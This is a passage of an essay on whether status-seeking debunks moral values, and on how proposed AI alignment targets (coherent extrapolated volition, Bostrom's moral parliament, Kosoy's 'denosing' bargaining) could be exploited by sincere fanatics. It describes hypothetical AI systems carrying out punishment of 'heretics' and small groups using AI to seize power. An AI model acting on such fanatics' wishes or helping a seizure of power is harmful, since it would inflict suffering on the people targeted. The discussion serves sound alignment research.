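Some philosophers have tried to limit which values debunking arguments undermine. According to Dale and Saad, Isaac Wiegman has tried to debunk retribution, while Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not benevolence towards everyone. Evolution easily explains why people care about themselves and their families, but concern for distant strangers does little to spread anyone's genes, so it may come from reason instead. This is a serious reply to arguments from evolution, but it works less well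 against an explanation based on status, because many groups, including Agnes's, admire people who help strangers.

Another reply is that people may value compassion partly because they have recognised that suffering is bad. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares this with mathematics. A clerk may learn arithmetic to get promoted, but a complete explanation of why he believes that 7 and 5 make 12 would mention that he can see it is true. If there are moral truths, Agnes may likewise have seen that the lepers' pain matters. But Ulrich will say that he has seen what heretics deserve, and to decide between them we would have to discuss pain and punishment directly, since knowing how either of them came to their opinion would not help.

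We could also ask what would remain of a value without the rewards and the false beliefs, instead of asking what caused it. Without Agnes's title and her hope of heaven, the lepers would still be in pain and she could still relieve it. Ulrich would lose one of his two reasons for burning people if he stopped believing in hell. This difference between them is real, but it comes from Ulrich's beliefs about the afterlife and has little to do with status. The test would not always favour kindness, either. Some people in the experiments paid to punish a cheat who would never know it, and some donors would presumably give nothing to a hospital that did not put their names on the wall.

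The philosopher Neil Levy argues that a concern for status need not taint a moral view. In "Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous" (2020), he says that showing others which norms we support is a central and proper function of moral discussion. People who do this may be sincere, and they also give others evidence, since confident condemnation by many people is some reason to think an act wrong, much as agreement among doctors is a reason to trust a diagnosis.

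In *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, Fanciullo and Hill reply that virtue signalling helps moral discussion only to the extent that it is a case of a broader practice they call norm signalling. When Agnes says that lepers deserve care, her neighbours may benefit from learning that she supports this norm, but it is harder to see how they benefit from her wish to look good.

Levy's defence also depends on people saying what they think. In the village where all ten people professed a view that only Ida and Jakob believed, counting stated opinions would have misled a visitor. Even if all ten had been sincere, they might have learned the view from the same preacher, and their agreement would then have been little better evidence than his word alone.

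If Levy is right, Agnes has no reason to be embarrassed that people admire her compassion. But the same defence applies to Ulrich, who also signals a commitment he really has, so it clears cruel values as well as kind ones of the charge that they are only about status.

Ulrich's critics may not need to show that his cruelty is inauthentic. Castellio's objection to the burning of Servetus, that killing a man does not defend a doctrine, is just as strong if Calvin was sincere. A woman burned at the stake suffers just as much whether her inquisitor is sincere or ambitious. Someone who objects to the burnings for this reason is assuming that her suffering matters, which is a moral view, so they can't claim to be neutral between Ulrich and Agnes. But Ulrich already accepts part of that view, since he thinks burning is terrible and wants to keep people out of hell for that reason.

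## What the answer means for AI built to act on human values

Castellio could object to burning heretics without knowing whether Calvin was sincere. People who want powerful AI to follow human values can't set that question aside so easily, because the AI would act on the answer. An AI that could identify Ulrich's true values would ignore his demands to punish heretics if he were only pretending to want it. But if he really wanted it, the AI might punish them for him, and do so more thoroughly than any inquisitor could.

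Nobody has built an AI that acts on the wishes of all humanity. A commenter on Thomas Cederborg's January 2025 post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, doubted that anyone would, because the people who build AI would rather it served their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg hoped the commenter was right but did not think it safe to assume so. Even if the first powerful AIs only follow instructions, somebody could later build one that acts on everyone's wishes.

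Cederborg and Wei Dai disagree about what persecutors valued, but they agree more about what to do. Dai would not want to rely on his guess that such harsh values are errors. Cederborg writes in the comments on *Managing risks while trying to do good* that any AI design has to be safe even if people mean what they say.

### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, set out the best-known plan for an AI that acts on human values in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to correct for mistakes like this on a much larger scale, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were.

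The AI would then act where these idealised wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account by Yudkowsky, gives the example that almost everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The strength of a wish counts as well as how many people hold it, so a strong wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

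Yudkowsky also discusses Fred, a man who hides his motives from himself. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up that reason. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred would want.

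Fred wishes he hated less, so an AI that imagined him as the person he wants to be would imagine someone gentler. The same method could produce a harsher Ulrich, because Ulrich wishes he felt less pity.

Yudkowsky argued against the obvious remedy of including people's compassion and leaving out their hatred. He said that anyone who prefers compassion to hatred has made a judgement, and that the AI should extrapolate this judgement along with the rest of the person. He also refused to build in a list of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. To test his plan, he imagined members of al-Qaeda who were building a superintelligent AI and were afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them not to program their present morality into it, so he thought he should follow the same advice.

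He admitted that the result might be terrible. If only 20 per cent of people turned out to be kind, the rest might agree on a rule that let anyone create conscious beings on a computer and torture them. His main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off but not change its plans.

### How a few fanatics could win

The AI needs a way to settle conflicts between people's idealised wishes. Arbital refers to a parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each person has a delegate who bargains and votes for them. The delegates have to act as if a lottery will pick one vote to carry out, although the votes are actually counted.

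This odd rule gives minorities something to bargain with. Without it, 51 per cent of people could do whatever they liked to the other 49. A few people who care intensely about animals could use the rule to protect them, since most others would gain little from hurting them.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues that the same rule would give extraordinary power to fanatics:

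1. A tiny number of fanatics sincerely want the AI to hurt everyone else, whom they regard as heretics, as much as possible.
2. Their delegates act as if each vote for this has some chance of deciding the outcome, so they will vote for it unless the others offer them something better.
3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the worst punishment in return for a large chance of a lesser one.
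4. The heretics' delegates also have to act as if the worst punishment might happen, and would rather accept the lesser one than take that risk.
5. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with numbers in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1 per cent of people are fanatics. For everyone else, heaven is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. A lottery with a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of hell is then worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. Everyone else would be slightly better off with nothing than with this lottery, so the fanatics could demand the entire future in return for not creating hell.

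| Value of hell to a heretic | Value of the lottery to a heretic |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 |

In the last case, the heretics' delegates would agree to a guaranteed punishment 99 times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg sees no limit on how bad the lesser punishment could be, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. A cleverer AI would therefore weaken the heretics' position.

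The third step requires fanatics who care more about making sure that no heretic escapes than about how much each one suffers. This seems plausible for someone who thinks it a moral duty to punish heretics. If the fanatics instead valued every unit of suffering equally, a certain punishment of −99 would be worth no more to them than a 1 per cent chance of −10,000, and no deal could make both sides better off. The heretics would then vote for heaven and win by 99 to 1, because the lottery never takes place.

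The argument also depends on the fanatics being sincere. Cederborg assumes that the delegates represent people perfectly, so if a man condemns heretics only to impress his neighbours, his delegate would never ask for heretics to be punished. The threat would disappear if all the fanatics were pretending, but very few sincere ones would be enough to bring it back.

### Repairs and replies

Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He wrote on Arbital that it was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from an imaginary lottery.

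Cederborg's own solution is that the AI should count a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten him. The first condition would need careful wording, though, because Augustine sincerely thought that fining Donatists showed concern for their well-being.

Cederborg argues that any AI that does what a large group wants would share the parliament's fault, because each person would have almost no influence over which wishes about them it adopts. His second example is an AI that scores each possible world by each person's wishes and picks the world with the highest total. Suppose the scores run from 0, for the worst thing the AI can think of, to 1, for the best. Gregg belongs to a religion that forbids all compromise, so he gives 1 to a world run exactly by his scriptures and 0 to every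 other world. The other 999 people would dislike living in Gregg's world, but each gives it 0.9995 because it is so much better than the worst tortures an AI could invent. Gregg's world gets a total of about 999.5, and a world that suits everyone else perfectly gets 999. The AI picks Gregg's world because he scores a mildly disappointing world as low as a catastrophic one.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, replied that CEV is only a provisional answer to the question of what an AI should aim for. He argued that nobody should let an AI pursue any such formula too forcefully, because every formula has hidden flaws. He suggested boundaries between people, like those around private homes or countries, with each person's values counting most inside their own. Cederborg did not think this answered his objection. He said that if someone planned to build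 an AI that minimises suffering, and each version turned out to kill everyone, he would expect that person eventually to stop blaming the wording and give up the goal.

Another reader guessed that no one would still want eternal torture after proper reflection, and suggested excluding any fanatics who did. The reader acknowledged that this could lead to a war over who else to exclude, but thought fanatics were unpopular enough to exclude safely. The reader also expected future minds to be capable of as much happiness as suffering. Hell would then be about as bad as heaven is good, as in the first row of the table, and 1 per cent of the population could extort very little. But this would not help people who still had ordinary human minds.

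### A private world for everyone

Vanessa Kosoy, who thinks people mostly pretend to hold the moral values they profess, suggested a different way to divide the future. At a minimum, she wrote, an AI could give each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. People who agreed on a way of life could share one. Dai asked how this could work when competing for status takes up so much of people's lives, and Kosoy answered that the AI could also create new people to live in each utopia.

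Dai then asked what would happen if a large group wanted to create a copy of someone to punish it. Kosoy first proposed that everyone bargain, with the understanding that everyone dies if they fail to agree, so nobody would accept an outcome worse than death. But she admitted that a famous person whom millions wanted to hurt might end up only slightly better off than dead.

She therefore added a step called "denosing", after the term "nosy preferences" for wishes about other people's lives. Let *x* stand for Konrad's own experiences, *z* for the experiences of all the other people in the bargain, and *y* for everything that nobody observes directly. His full preferences give each combination a value *u*(*x*, *z*, *y*). His denosed preferences are

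*D*(*x*, *y*) = the highest value of *u*(*x*, *z*, *y*) for any *z*

The AI treats Konrad as if everyone else's experiences were already as he would like them to be, so he has no reason to bargain over them. People first bargain using preferences adjusted in this way. They then bargain again using their full preferences, and if they can't agree on any change, the result of the first round stands.

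Suppose Konrad and a heretic named Vera are the only two people left. He will never see her again, so nothing that happens to her affects his life. Death is worth 0 to each of them.

| | Vera lives freely | Vera does penance | The AI torments Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 10 | 7 | −50 |
| Konrad, if he really wants her punished | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Konrad, if he is pretending | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, one of two that Kosoy considered, multiplies the two people's gains and picks the outcome with the highest result. If Konrad really wants Vera punished, her freedom scores 4 × 10 = 40 and her penance scores 9 × 7 = 63, so without denosing she has to do penance.

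With denosing, the AI assigns Konrad a value of 10 for every outcome, because it evaluates each one as if Vera were suffering as much as he wants. Her freedom now scores 100 and her penance 70, so she goes free. In the second round Konrad would like to change this, but Vera refuses because she would be worse off. If he also wanted her to have a garden, and she wanted one too, she could get it in the second round.

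If Konrad is pretending and the AI can tell, Vera's freedom scores 100 even without denosing. If the AI believes him, it makes Vera do penance, which she hates and he does not care about. Denosing protects her in either case, so the AI doesn't have to find out whether he is sincere. Konrad loses nothing from denosing if he is pretending, but if he is sincere, he gets 4 points instead of 9. Kosoy would accept this because she would rather tolerate distant things she disapproves of than let other people control her life. For example, if most people disliked gay sex and wanted to stop it everywhere, she would not want the AI to enforce their wish.

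Other participants found gaps in the proposal. Konrad might want to feel Vera's suffering in every detail. Denosing would leave this wish alone because it concerns his own experience, but to satisfy it the AI might have to create a copy of Vera that really suffered. Kosoy hoped that a more advanced mathematical theory would let the AI satisfy such a wish without simulating anyone, but she had not worked out that theory.

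Konrad could also ask for newly created heretics to punish. The bargain protects only people who are alive when the AI starts, and the treatment of anyone who comes later depends on what those people want. Kosoy agreed that this could be bad, although she still preferred it to human extinction. If other people cared strongly about the new heretics and Konrad cared only a little about punishing them, the others could offer him something in exchange for giving it up.

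### Why people would lie to the AI

If an AI divides the future according to what people say they want, they have an incentive to lie. Without denosing, Vera could say that she would rather die than do penance. If the AI believed her, her freedom would be the only outcome that she and Konrad both preferred to death, and she would gain 3 points. Konrad could protect himself by saying that he would rather die than see her go free. If they both lied, the AI would find no outcome acceptable to both and would let them die, although both would actually rather live, whether Vera went free or did penance.

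Denosing removes this lie, because Konrad's opinion of Vera's life no longer counts in the first round, but he could still exaggerate what he needs for himself. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer who knew what that person really wanted and bargained for them. Dai objected that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie as their clients. Each lawyer would have to balance a better deal against a greater risk of no deal, so there would always be some chance of everyone dying.

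Kosoy agreed that her solution was not very satisfactory. An AI might instead read people's preferences from their brains, or use perfect lie detectors, though she wondered whether the detectors would catch people who had deceived themselves. It might also learn from records of how people behaved before they had any reason to lie to an AI. But those records would be full of things people said to impress or appease one another, so the AI would have the same difficulty as a historian reading Red Guard newsletters.

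Some people might also truthfully reject every deal. Cederborg imagines someone who thinks an AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and who would sincerely prefer no AI to one that neglected this duty. Kosoy expected that the bargain might have to leave out a few extreme people. One reader asked where to draw the line, and pointed out that a rule excluding people who would risk everyone's death might also rule out altruists who feared creating enormous suffering.

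### Fewer doubts and longer purges

Dai worries that AI could do harm by giving people the moral help they ask for. He suspects that people who ask to become more moral partly want fewer doubts, and a helpful AI might take those doubts away. He also worries that AI might lock people into their current religious beliefs because they value faith so much. He has suggested, as a half-formed idea, that AI could encourage people to reason well, so that they eventually give up false religious beliefs and the values that rest on them.

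People could also use AI advisers to compete for status, and Dai points out that moral philosophers might do so too. He doubts that better-organised public debate would solve the problem, because people disagree about which arguments are good and are reluctant to admit that status affects their moral views. He thinks this reluctance might remain however much technology and philosophy improve.

His worst scenario is a new Cultural Revolution with AI on the side of the persecutors. He recalls that almost everyone who kept a diary during the first one, including his parents, either burned it or had it used as evidence of forbidden thoughts. In a future purge, many people would have no way to destroy the equivalent records. He says the first one ended because people grew exhausted and Mao died, and that with AI, both of these might fail to happen.

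Another commenter shared the worry but thought that a milder version, in which people lose their jobs and reputations, was much more likely. The commenter argued that no American president could start a Cultural Revolution today, so China in 1966 must have been different in other ways. The history of the Chinese campaigns partly supports Dai. Most of the killing stopped years before Mao died, but it stopped when the leadership changed its orders. The persecution had always needed large numbers of officials, soldiers and militiamen, and leaders who could replace them with machines would not have to worry about people becoming exhausted.

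Dai would prefer to pause AI development and use the time to learn how to make AI good at philosophy. He fears that this will be harder than making it good at science, because developers train AI on huge amounts of data or with quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. He has also considered the more hopeful possibility that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers do not have to wait for experiments.

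### Whether reflection would soften fanatics

David Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, worry less about an AI that disobeys its owner than about one that obeys a fanatic. They write that an AI that did what Stalin wanted would probably not bring about a utopia. They define fanaticism by three traits: complete certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. Each trait makes it harder to rely on reflection, because fanatics see no need to reflect, regard compromise with people they consider evil as betrayal, and may use force to lock in their present values before anyone can change them.

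Althaus and colleagues suspect that some fanatics might keep their values even after ideal reflection, though nobody can test this yet. But they think fanatics differ. Some followers only conform, others are opportunists, and many are ordinary people looking for meaning who could later change. They also don't think strong moral conviction is enough to make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King, their example, held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

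They would therefore rather keep fanatics from controlling powerful AI than count on persuading them. Their proposals include controlling who can get large amounts of computing power, protecting AI systems from theft, and preventing small groups from using AI to seize power. These measures don't require knowing whether a would-be dictator is sincere. They also suggest training AIs to be wise and benevolent, although whoever does the training has to decide what counts as benevolent.

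Yudkowsky was more hopeful in 2004. He argued that anyone who thinks most people are rotten must be comparing them with something better, and that the idea of something better came from a human mind. He thought the wish to be a better person was probably common to all cultures, but called this intuition worthless as evidence. A shared wish to be better would also be little comfort if people disagreed about what "better" means, as Fred and Ulrich do.

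He also suggested that an AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A small minority could then stop the AI from building a hell, even if the fanatics sincerely wanted one. Within days he decided not to build this rule in from the start, because it might make the AI's first design too hard to correct. Fanatics could also try to use the rule to block a world in which heretics go free. The designers would have to decide in advance that leaving Vera alone does not count as doing something to Konrad.
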